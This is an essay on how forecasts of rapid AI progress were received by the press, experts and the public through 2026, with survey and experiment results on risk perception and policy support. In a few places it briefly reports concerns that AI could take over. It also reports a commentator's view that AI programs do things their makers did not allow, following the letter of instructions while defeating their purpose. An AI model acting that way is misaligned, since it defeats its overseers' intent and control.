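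Forecasts that mention uncertainty may reach fewer people. Rode and Fischbeck found that apocalyptic climate forecasts had a smaller presence online when they mentioned uncertainty, and that scientists mentioned it far more often than other forecasters did. Similarly, the title of *AI 2027* became much better known than its authors' later median dates.

No experiment has shown whether missed AI forecasts make people less likely to believe new ones, and the comparison with weather has limits. One agency issues every tornado warning, and people learn within the hour whether it was right, whereas AI forecasts come from dozens of people using different definitions and take years to check. The limited survey evidence doesn't suggest that the public is tired of them. In the 2023 AIMS survey, Americans typically expected AGI in two years. Those years passed without general agreement that it had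 arrived, yet in autumn 2025 about half of the respondents to another poll expected expert-level AI within two years. The surveys used different questions, but people evidently still found near dates plausible. Many had probably forgotten the earlier dates or had never thought of them as promises.

### When experts disagree

Psychologists have studied the effect of expert agreement mostly through climate change. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues told Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Participants' estimates of scientific agreement rose by about 13 percentage points. Those whose estimates rose also became somewhat more convinced of climate change and more worried about it, which in turn made them somewhat more supportive of action. The researchers call perceived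 consensus a "gateway" because it leads to the other beliefs.

Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) repeated a test of the gateway belief model with more than 10,000 people in 27 countries. A message about the scientific consensus on climate change strongly changed what people thought scientists believed. It only slightly changed their own beliefs and worry, and had no direct effect on support for public action.

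AI forecasters couldn't send a message like that, because no view has 97% agreement among them. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. Half of the people in Epoch AI's sample expected AI that met an even higher standard by the same year. Epoch's respondents answered more than two years later and were mostly newsletter readers, but newer evidence and self-selection are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Understanding AI describes a 2025 conference in Berkeley full of people who expected superhuman AI soon, while skeptics elsewhere thought AI was "practically useless".

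People who follow AI closely can still disagree about how fast it is progressing. A Vox journalist found that the AI researcher François Chollet and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, both very well informed, had reached reasonable but contradictory conclusions. The journalist wondered how someone who knew less than either could tell which was right.

Someone with no reason to prefer a forecaster who gives AGI by 2030 a 1% chance over one who gives it 50% can take the average, which is about 25%. Plenty of people insure their houses against much smaller risks. Disagreement among forecasters is a good reason to doubt anyone who is certain, but it doesn't justify acting as if the later date were correct, though people may well think it does. If a clear consensus makes people somewhat more willing to believe experts, open disagreement probably makes them less willing, but researchers would need to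 test this with AI forecasts to be sure.

News coverage can make a disagreement look more even than it is. Koehler (2016) gave people exact counts of how many economists took each side of a question. When he added a comment from one economist on each side, people became worse at distinguishing questions on which economists agreed from questions on which they were split. A television debate between a believer and a skeptic about AI probably has a similar effect, but it distorts less than a debate about whether the climate is warming, because experts are divided about AI.

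### AI as a normal technology

The best-known alternative to the rapid forecasts is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who compare AI to electricity. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI and that its effects will spread over decades, not that it is unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating steps that the rapid forecasts tend to treat as one. Researchers improve AI methods, companies build products with them, people start using the products, and finally organizations rearrange their work to get the full benefit. Each step has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, when they redesigned whole factories around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower adoption where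 mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because users need proof that a system is reliable as well as capable.

They also doubt that test scores reveal much about usefulness. A model can pass the bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job, because exams test skills that are easy to measure. They reject the idea that greater intelligence automatically brings power over the world, because power also depends on access to money, machines and people, which humans can withhold. They therefore want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and oppose drastic measures that assume superintelligence is near.

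The evidence since then is mixed. The annualized revenue of the three companies in Epoch AI's survey grew from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion in a single year, which is hard to reconcile with slow adoption. But people can pay for AI without reorganizing their work around it, and the lack of any large effect on economic growth so far is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Epoch AI thinks its results largely support Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the skeptics do, though revenue may be an exception.

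The more serious reply is that the most important changes may not depend on the wider economy adopting AI. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up research inside one company, whose engineers can adopt a new model the day it is ready. The company's models could keep improving even if hospitals and law firms went on working as before. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled is some evidence for this, although progress there still depends on computing power and experiments, which more capable models can't speed up as easily. Slow adoption also gives little protection against misuse, because a criminal can use AI to find a flaw in a bank's software whether or not the bank has adopted AI.

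*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agree about more than their titles suggest. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, says that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds a strong form of AGI, and that it would no longer be normal if this happened within the next decade. The two sides mainly disagree about how likely that is. Both expect life to look fairly ordinary until strong AGI is built, so people can't tell from everyday experience which side is right.

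## How progress reports were received

Daily life offers little evidence about whether superintelligence is near, so people interpret news of AI progress through what they already believe. Their beliefs determine both their initial estimates and how much weight they give the news. Two people can therefore start with the same estimate, hear the same news, and reach different conclusions without either making an arithmetic mistake. Suppose both think there is a 10% chance that AI will become dangerous within a decade, and both hear an AI researcher warn that it will. One thinks a researcher would be four times as likely to say this if it were true as if it were false, which raises her estimate to about 31%. The other thinks AI companies encourage such talk whether or not it is true, so he stays at 10% however many warnings he hears.

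### *AI 2027* and its critics

*AI 2027* drew almost a million visitors to its website within weeks of its publication in April 2025, by its team's count. Another 166,000 people had watched the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interview two of its authors. Team members also appeared on a New York Times podcast and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). This was a large audience for a forecast but a small part of the public. If every visitor to the website had been a different American adult, they would have made up less than half of one percent of the country's adults.

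Readers who already expected rapid change could accept the scenario without accepting its dates. One commenter wrote that it matched what he had been thinking for two years, and that "even 10% of it would be enough to redraw the map". A delay of several years would hardly count against the scenario for him.

The best-known critics mostly agreed that AI mattered but disputed particular steps in the argument. Philip, who hosts the YouTube channel AI Explained, expected AI to beat humans on every public test by 2027 or 2028. But he thought weaknesses would remain wherever specialist companies owned the necessary data. He also thought a system that succeeds 80% of the time is far too unreliable to run unsupervised. The writer Azeem Azhar calculated that tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced data center by 15–17%. The authors replied that the computing power used for the largest AI model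 grows about fourfold each year, so a 17% setback delays that growth by about six weeks.

Steve Newman's objection went deeper. He took the forecast to require AI research to run about 250 times faster than it would without AI's help, and called this a bet against Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by

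$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

$S$ cannot exceed $1/(1-f)$, however large $s$ gets. A 250-fold speed-up therefore requires that less than 0.4% of the original work stay at its old pace, and Newman thought at least one bottleneck would be bigger than that.

The scenario's authors endorsed a reply by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that once an AI is better than the best humans at every part of research, no research task still has to be done by a human at human speed. Greenblatt agreed that the supply of computing power for experiments could still seriously limit progress, and that Newman's point has some force at the earlier stage, when AI has surpassed humans only at coding. The disagreement is therefore about how much a brilliant researcher can learn from a fixed number of experiments, which hardly any reader of the scenario could judge.

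AI 2027 also invited skeptics to bet against it. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit risked $800 to win $100 that the scenario would prove less accurate than a forecast Kokotajlo had written in 2021, odds that make sense only for someone at least 89% sure. The authors found that most of the other offers were effectively the same bet on whether AI progress would explode in 2027 or 2028.

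### A year in the title

The title worried some people who shared the authors' fears about AI. One complained that it gained short-term attention but sacrificed credibility that the authors would need once 2027 arrived. Others expected readers to treat a 10% chance of disaster as either "it won't happen" or "it will". A vivid story might persuade people that a disaster would happen, and they could then feel cheated when the year passed without one.

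One defender argued that the year in the title would make little difference. If AI has plainly transformed the world by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the title against the authors, and if it hasn't, calling the scenario *AI 2029* wouldn't have helped them. This argument overlooks the possibility of a transformation in 2028 or 2029, roughly where Kokotajlo's own median lay. In that case, a later title would have looked prescient, while the actual one would look like a false alarm despite being only a year or two early.

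A better defence is that fewer people would have read the scenario under a vaguer name, and that people who sincerely expect something soon should say so in a way that can be proved wrong. The authors chose the title after a survey among themselves. Kokotajlo's first choice, *What 2027 Looks Like*, also contained the year. He later thought that only one of his top three, *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, would have been better.

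### How the press read the new dates

In November 2025 the *AI 2027* team added a note to the scenario's front page as a reminder that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median. The confusion continued at the end of the year, when the team published a new forecasting model and newspapers reported it as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The trade press took the new forecast as good news. For example, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* quoted the AI risk expert Malcolm Murray as saying that a scenario like *AI 2027* would need AI with many more practical skills.

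The authors replied in January with AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They objected that several newspapers had implied they were once confident about 2027, and had compared the old most-likely year with a new median. Some had also taken figures from the project's website for Kokotajlo's opinion when they came from his colleague Eli Lifland's settings. The post includes a history of both men's medians for AGI, by which they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work:

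| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Newspapers correctly reported that the forecasts had moved later. Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, though using the year in the title of *AI 2027* as the starting point would overstate the change as about three and a half. The phrase "expert delays timeline" left out a larger shift toward earlier dates over the preceding years. Lifland's median was still 25 years earlier than it had been in 2021, and Kokotajlo's had been around 2070 as recently as 2018. Someone who saw only the January headlines would reasonably have concluded that the forecasters were backing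 down.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier again, under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" A much larger change came in November, after METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Lifland and colleagues now estimated a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors, but they didn't expect these to change the overall conclusion.

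The news travelled quickly. A Chinese news portal's report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) (roughly "Former OpenAI researcher changes his story"), appeared two days later and gave the uncertainty more space than the January headlines had. METR had estimated that scores on a combined index of tests were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Applied to the 1.9, that guess gives

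$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 1.7$$

which matches the AI-driven speed-up that had so surprised the forecasters. With the lowest of METR's alternative figures, the same formula gives only 1.08. 凤凰网 told its readers that the 80% was a guess, and that METR's public report left out the evidence for one of its main conclusions.

A week later the American defense news site Defense One published *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), whose headline went on to say that superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year". Within ten months, the news had gone from an expert delaying his forecast to experts admitting that their forecasts had been too slow, so a reader with no view of her own could fairly distrust both stories.

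Some well-informed people changed their minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported that Patel, who had long stressed how slowly AI was becoming useful, now expected superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thought AI could be in a position to take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. Mowshowitz also devoted a section of his round-up to the many people who remained skeptical.

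### The 23% that was not a probability

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of LEAP, its expert panel. Journalists soon used them to challenge predictions by the heads of AI companies. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* compared the results with Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. It reported that the experts gave the leaders' rapid timeline "only a 23% chance". In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days and independently finds new cures for cancer.

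The number could support the opposite headline, even taken at face value. Experts gave such a future a nearly one-in-four chance of arriving within five years, which should have startled anyone who had thought that impossible. The word "only" makes sense to a reader who starts from the company leaders' claims.

But the Forecasting Research Institute had asked the experts to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for reality, not how likely each scenario was. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, compared this to an election, in which a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55% chance of winning.

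To see how much the difference matters, let $q$ be an expert's probability that the rapid scenario will fit best. Let $v_1$ be the share of the panel she expects to choose it if it does fit best, and $v_0$ the share who would choose it anyway if it doesn't. Her expected vote share is

$$V = q\,v_1 + (1-q)\,v_0$$

If an expert expects the panel always to be unanimous and right, a vote share of 23% does mean a probability of 23%. But if she expects 60% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario when it is correct and 20% to choose it when it isn't, the same 23% implies a probability of only 7.5%. Readers can't tell from the published figure which kind of panel the experts had in mind.

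Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the question. He argued that forecasters try harder when the institute can reward accuracy, which requires an observable outcome. The institute can count the panel's votes in 2030. He also thought it legitimate to treat the shares as probabilities, because the method relies on the wisdom of crowds, but agreed that the report should have made this clearer. By December 2 the institute had changed its text to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard gave much of the credit to another forum user, titotal, who later published a full explanation of the error.

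Bouchard had first made a different complaint, that even the *slow* scenario was wildly ambitious. In it, AI does half of all freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and makes songs as good as a major label's. Bouchard worried that offering nothing slower would lead people to expect more progress. Murphy replied that some others thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The same report therefore seemed exaggerated to one skeptic and gave a journalist grounds to challenge Silicon Valley's claims. Its readers disagreed about what AI could already do in 2025 as well as what it would be able to do in 2030.

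The correction appeared on page 32 of the report and in a forum post, where few of Gizmodo's readers were likely to see it. Karger and colleagues avoided the problem in their later study for the institute by asking for probabilities directly.

### Early 2026, from essays to a model

Two pieces of writing in February 2026 were shared far beyond the usual audience for AI forecasts. In "Something Big Is Happening", the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer compared the moment to February 2020, when most people had not yet noticed the pandemic. His main evidence was his own work, much of which he said AI could now do without him. Readers who already used the latest models for programming could check this against their own experience, but others had to decide whether to trust an AI entrepreneur's account.

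Later that month Citrini Research, a firm that writes for investors, published a fictional memo dated June 2028 in which AI has put huge numbers of office workers out of work and set off a financial crisis. Shares in several of the companies it named fell on the next trading day, although other news was also moving markets. Investors can react strongly to a forecast even if they think it is probably wrong. If a company would lose 80% of its value in the scenario, and investors raise the chance of that scenario from 5% to 10%, its shares should drop by about 4%. A poll respondent who raised her estimate by the same amount would still answer "unlikely".

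Anthropic's Mythos preview, in April 2026, demonstrated an ability instead of predicting one, so it should have been harder to dismiss than an essay. But because Anthropic withheld the model over the security flaws it could find, most people couldn't try it and had to trust the company or the few outsiders with access. To someone who thinks AI companies exaggerate danger to seem important, calling a product too dangerous to release looks like advertising. The software companies that received reports of real flaws had much better evidence, since they could check each one.

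Even forecasters who took Mythos seriously discounted some of the evidence about it. The AI Futures Project compared two surveys in which Anthropic employees estimated how much AI sped up their coding. They estimated a 1.25-fold speed-up with a model from September 2025 and a fourfold speed-up with Mythos. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the gain over working without AI rose from 25% to 300% in seven months, doubling about every two months. But the first survey selected heavy users and reported a median, while the second reported a geometric mean. The forecasters also suspected that employees overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at only twofold and the doubling time at five months. By August, the group had moved its forecast dates only slightly earlier.

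The general public gave little sign of being more impressed. Seven or eight weeks after the announcement, more Americans in a YouGov poll still rated AI's thinking below humans' than above it. (YouGov had not asked the same people in March, so Mythos could have raised a figure that was lower before.)

### A resignation and a call to slow down

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. People still working at the company backed his warning that AI could kill everyone, which might otherwise have been taken as the opinion of one unhappy junior employee. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks said AI developers continue partly because of "commercial incentives" and partly because they think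 less responsible rivals would otherwise develop the technology first. Companies don't usually say that they are risking human extinction partly for money, so Marks's statement is hard to read as promotion.

Journalists who rarely wrote about AI forecasts treated the story as a political failure. Jim VandeHei thought Congress should clear its schedule to understand what was coming out of the industry, but doubted it would. Eric Michael Garcia of The Independent was "aghast" that lawmakers had held almost no hearings on AI's dangers. Both could reach that view without judging a trend line, as long as they believed the people building AI were sincere.

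The political commentator Charlie Sykes also thought the warnings deserved attention (*Begun the AI Wars Have*, 2026). But he told readers he would get to the end of the world in a moment, and first covered other news, including a promise of $5,000 checks and the price of oil. By September 11, the liberal site Talking Points Memo was writing in *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse* that "we're now flooded with articles about the threat of AI".

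Outlets on both the American right and left were suspicious of the warnings. The conservative blog HotAir ran *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?* (Welborn, 2026), and the liberal site Talking Points Memo ran *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* less than three weeks later. People who already distrusted the warnings saw a motive for them in Amodei's essay, which called for a joint slowdown that he termed "pacing the frontier."

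In *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts*, published in Talking Points Memo, the site's founder, Josh Marshall, considered why leading AI companies might want a slowdown. It would roughly freeze their advantage and let them earn money from ordinary AI products while spending less on risky research that would not pay off before they went public. He also distrusted the "rationalist" subculture, whose members spend a lot of time imagining how humanity might end, and thought many people raising the alarm knew little about the sciences of mind they discussed.

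But Marshall didn't conclude that the danger was invented. He tried to ignore what experts said AI systems "wanted" and to look only at what the programs had done. He thought they really did often do things their makers had neither predicted nor allowed. He compared giving them instructions to writing a contract for someone clever enough to obey its letter and defeat its purpose. The reported behavior partly persuaded him, although he had very little confidence in the people reporting it. A poll that month found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of extinction. In Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, he took this mainly as a sign of how deeply people disliked AI.

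Marshall was also looking for someone else to trust. He first pointed readers to Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*. By October 8, in Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, he still didn't know who was reliable, but he had turned to a report from the RAND Corporation, a think tank close to the US government. He found its discussion of existential risk hard to follow but thought its recommendations sensible, including that developers should show new systems are safe before releasing them and that public institutions should have a say.

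*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gave the fullest reply to the suspicions. Alexander cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without ties to companies, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. He also argued that the warnings would be a very stupid plot to raise share prices. Alexander co-authored *AI 2027*, so he is not neutral, but the survey is strong evidence that the fear didn't start as company marketing. It doesn't answer Marshall's narrower point, because people can sincerely fear AI and still prefer the kind of slowdown that suits their employer.

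### The mathematical proofs

In October and November 2026, AI systems proved several famous conjectures. Outsiders can check the proofs, so these results should be among the hardest to dismiss as hype.

Readers without mathematical training, though, have to rely on mathematicians to tell them that the problem was hard, and then work out what the proof implies about anything they care about. Someone who expects superintelligence sees original thinking at the highest level, while someone who expects AI to remain a useful tool can point out that few jobs have answers a computer can check. Both accept the proof, so another one won't settle their disagreement. They would learn more from repeated successes at work that no computer can grade.

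News of unexpectedly fast progress can easily end up in a story that suggests the opposite, as an earlier mathematical success shows. Near the end of its article on LEAP, Gizmodo mentioned that experts had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters in 2035, but a Google system did so in July 2025. This was a good reason to wonder whether experts were underestimating AI again, but it came after a headline and a dozen paragraphs that used the experts' caution against the company leaders.

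The forecasters themselves changed their minds in November more because of METR's investigation of Anthropic than because of the proofs, and Croxton also led with AI speeding up research. METR's estimate is more direct evidence of how soon AI will improve itself than a famous proof, which shows that AI can do something very difficult.

### What moved opinion

Up to the summer of 2026, forecasts and demonstrations had done little to make AI a leading public issue. In August the AI Futures Project called public salience its "biggest predictive error". The survey it had used to measure salience showed no movement towards the scenario's figures, even though *AI 2027*, the February essays and Mythos had all come out. The group thought AI seemed more prominent than a year before and wondered whether it had chosen the wrong measure. It may have, since a question about the country's most important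 problem can miss a concern that many people share but few rank first.

Coxon's resignation probably did more than any forecast to bring the subject to people who didn't follow AI. Commentators on the left and right discussed it within days, and Marshall was still writing about the danger a month later. Anyone can understand a man quitting because he thinks his employer might get people killed. Specialists changed their timelines more in November, in response to METR's audit, which few laypeople could have evaluated. Insiders' conduct therefore seems likely to have had the largest effect on public attention, and measurements the largest effect on expert timelines.

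The order of events can't prove that Coxon's resignation changed public opinion. In the week before Coxon resigned, two members of Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Amodei's essay followed within days of the resignation, two AI companies were preparing to sell shares, and AI solved a major open problem in mathematics the same month, all during a midterm election campaign. A poll taken in mid-September measured the combined effect of these events, along with any trend already under way. Two polls of about 2,000 people can also easily differ by three percentage points by chance, so a small effect of any one event would be undetectable.

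Influence can also be delayed or reversed. *AI 2027* may have changed few minds when it appeared but given reporters a story that made Coxon's warning understandable seventeen months later. If so, a before-and-after comparison would credit the resignation with some of the scenario's effect. Editors may also have published so much about AI in September because their readers were already worried.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by randomly assigning people to see a forecast, a demonstration, a resignation statement or an unrelated article, then asking them when they expect superintelligence and how concerned they are, both immediately and a month later. They would need to ask both questions because a resignation might frighten people without making them expect superintelligence sooner. Participants would still see only one item once, whereas in September people heard about the same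 resignation for weeks from news sites, politicians and friends.

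## Whether belief in near dates changes what voters demand

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether earlier dates for advanced AI make people want more from their government. They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to replace people in many kinds of work, from software engineering to nursing. The first group read that this AI would arrive in 2026, the second in 2030 and the third in 2060. The fourth group got no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would take over their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and gave views on several policies.

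Reading a forecast date made almost no difference to the policies people wanted in an experiment by Menon and Zhang, published in *The Journal of Politics*. According to the abstract, given in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining, and they did not generally increase concern about job loss. Combined, the three groups that read a date were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but they did not want more from the government.

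UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a news article from Menon's university, first reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about their jobs, and later that people who read about imminent breakthroughs were not significantly more alarmed. Only the later statement fits the abstract. The headline also overstates the finding, because the experiment measured whether a forecast added to people's worries, and many people are already worried. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 62% to 75%.

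### Why only the 2060 date raised worry

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which holds that people picture distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete detail. By this reasoning, a nurse who reads that AI could do her job within two years should think about her rent, while one who reads that it could do so by 2060 should think vaguely about the future of work. The nearer date should therefore cause more worry and more demand for help.

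UC Merced reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggested that people may have found this forecast more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. That would fit construal level theory, which holds that unlikely events feel remote in much the same way as distant ones, so an early date that sounds implausible may not feel close. But Menon and Zhang did not test how credible people found the forecasts, and the explanation has some problems.

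The difference between the two dates' effects may be due to chance. If the groups were about equal, each had some 610 people, and a gap between two groups on a yes-or-no question would have to be about 5.6 percentage points to be statistically significant. For example, if the 2060 forecast had raised worry by six points and the 2026 forecast by four, only the six-point effect would be significant, but the two-point difference could easily be noise. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* states that the 2060 date caused more worry than the 2026 date, which is a stronger claim than the one in the abstract.

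ScienceBlog also reports that the worry was about losing jobs within the next decade. If so, credibility is an odd explanation, because someone who fully believed that AI would arrive in 2060 would have little reason to fear it before 2034. Americans also may not have found 2026 hard to believe, since respondents to the 2023 AIMS survey typically expected AGI within two years, though they may still have doubted that AI would replace nurses that soon. Perhaps reading about AI and jobs made people a little uneasy regardless of the date.

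### Reading a date and believing it

Menon and Zhang varied what people read, which is not the same as what they believed. People who read a forecast expected automation somewhat sooner, but their expectations barely moved. Let $p$ be the share of readers whom a forecast convinces of an early date, and $b$ the number of percentage points by which being convinced raises support for a policy. Average support then rises by only

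$$\Delta = p \times b$$

If the forecast convinces 10% of readers and raises their support by 20 points, average support rises by only two points, far too little for groups of 610 to detect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that showing people an early date once does little to change their policy views, but much weaker evidence about people who have come to believe the date.

The result also covers only some policies. Menon and Zhang asked about help for displaced workers, limits on automation and funding for AI research, but not about safety tests or a pause in development. Someone who became afraid of superintelligence might want strict safety tests and see no need for a basic income.

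Still, the null result fits earlier research. Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) summarizes three experiments in which Zhang found that making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for it. It also didn't reduce opposition to globalization, as it might have if people had started to blame machines instead of trade for lost jobs. Menon and Zhang note that studies of other risks have also found that making a danger feel closer does not necessarily increase support for measures against it.

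### Messages that changed policy views

A larger experiment did change what people wanted. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Most read a statement by an invented politician. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. In the control group, which read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

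| Statement | Change in the share wanting intervention | Change in the share mentioning job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points |

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because Menon and Zhang's used smaller groups and would have had about a one-in-three chance of missing an effect of 6.7 points. The messages also differed. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, politicians described what AI would do to workers and promised to do something about it, while Menon and Zhang's forecasts described a problem and gave a date but offered no remedy.

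However, the effect was less specific than the table suggests. When Battiston and colleagues asked people to choose among particular policies, all three statements slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. People who had just read that AI would be good for the economy moved in much the same direction as people who had read that it would be bad, though the two groups differed clearly on a tax on robots.

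None of this made people more willing to act. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign a Change.org petition about AI and automation. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered that willingness by about three points. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they intended to sign, but only about 3% of the sample did.

Seeing AI do one's own work may have a more specific effect. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues, who showed workers videos of a language model performing their occupation's most frequent core task. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as AI regulation and an automation tax, but not support for redistribution. A worker who watches a chatbot do part of her job learns that the change concerns her personally, which she would not learn from a forecast date alone.

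Beliefs about who will lose from AI are also correlated with policy views. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, many of whom thought that AI would harm consumers and replace workers' skills. People who held such beliefs were more likely to support policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. The survey can't show whether the beliefs or the policy views came first, and people who already favour protecting jobs may be quicker to see AI as a threat.

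In pandemic experiments, Lammers and colleagues found that correcting people's understanding of how fast cases grow raised their support for social distancing. This remains the best evidence that a better grasp of speed changes what people want. But those people already accepted that the virus was spreading, and distancing was an obvious way to slow it. People who hear a forecast of AGI by 2030 have to decide whether AGI would hurt them and which law would help, so they could accept the date and still not know what to ask for.

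### Opinion after the September warnings

Several national polls followed the warnings from AI company staff in September 2026. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on September 18 that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but that they want to slow AI development, not stop it. Later that month, the Associated Press and the research organization NORC surveyed 2,140 adults for AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Their results fit together well with those from Quinnipiac and from Public First's poll for Politico:

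| Poll | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico, September 13–15 | Risk that AI will wipe out humanity | 63% see at least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, released September 30 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
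| Quinnipiac University Poll | What US companies should do about powerful AI | 30% stop until someone can evaluate its safety, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| AP-NORC | Keeping AI under human control as a government priority | About 80% call it extremely or very important |

When Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, so fear of AI acting by itself is not the main reason for this support. For the Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed two people whose concerns do not depend on when superintelligence arrives: a science teacher in Utah who wanted to protect children and privacy, and a truck driver in Minnesota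 who feared for his job.

The results on extinction may be less dramatic than they look. A person who sees a "moderate" risk might mean 2% or 40%. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on June 3, 27% thought it *likely* that AI would cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The September warnings may have raised the share who are afraid, but "likely" is much stronger than "moderate risk", so the gap between 27% and 63% doesn't measure a change in opinion.

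The available comparable figures show little sign of a sudden shift. In YouGov's poll in late May and early June, 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 64% in AP-NORC's late September poll. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its March poll. The warnings could have made people more afraid of extinction without changing either answer, since many of the most alarmed probably already thought AI was moving too fast.

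None of the results in the table depends on a date. Someone who fears that AI will end humanity in 2090 gives the same answer to Quinnipiac as someone who fears it by 2030. Even if the warnings made people more supportive of regulation, the polls couldn't show that earlier dates were the reason.

### Regulation had majority support years earlier

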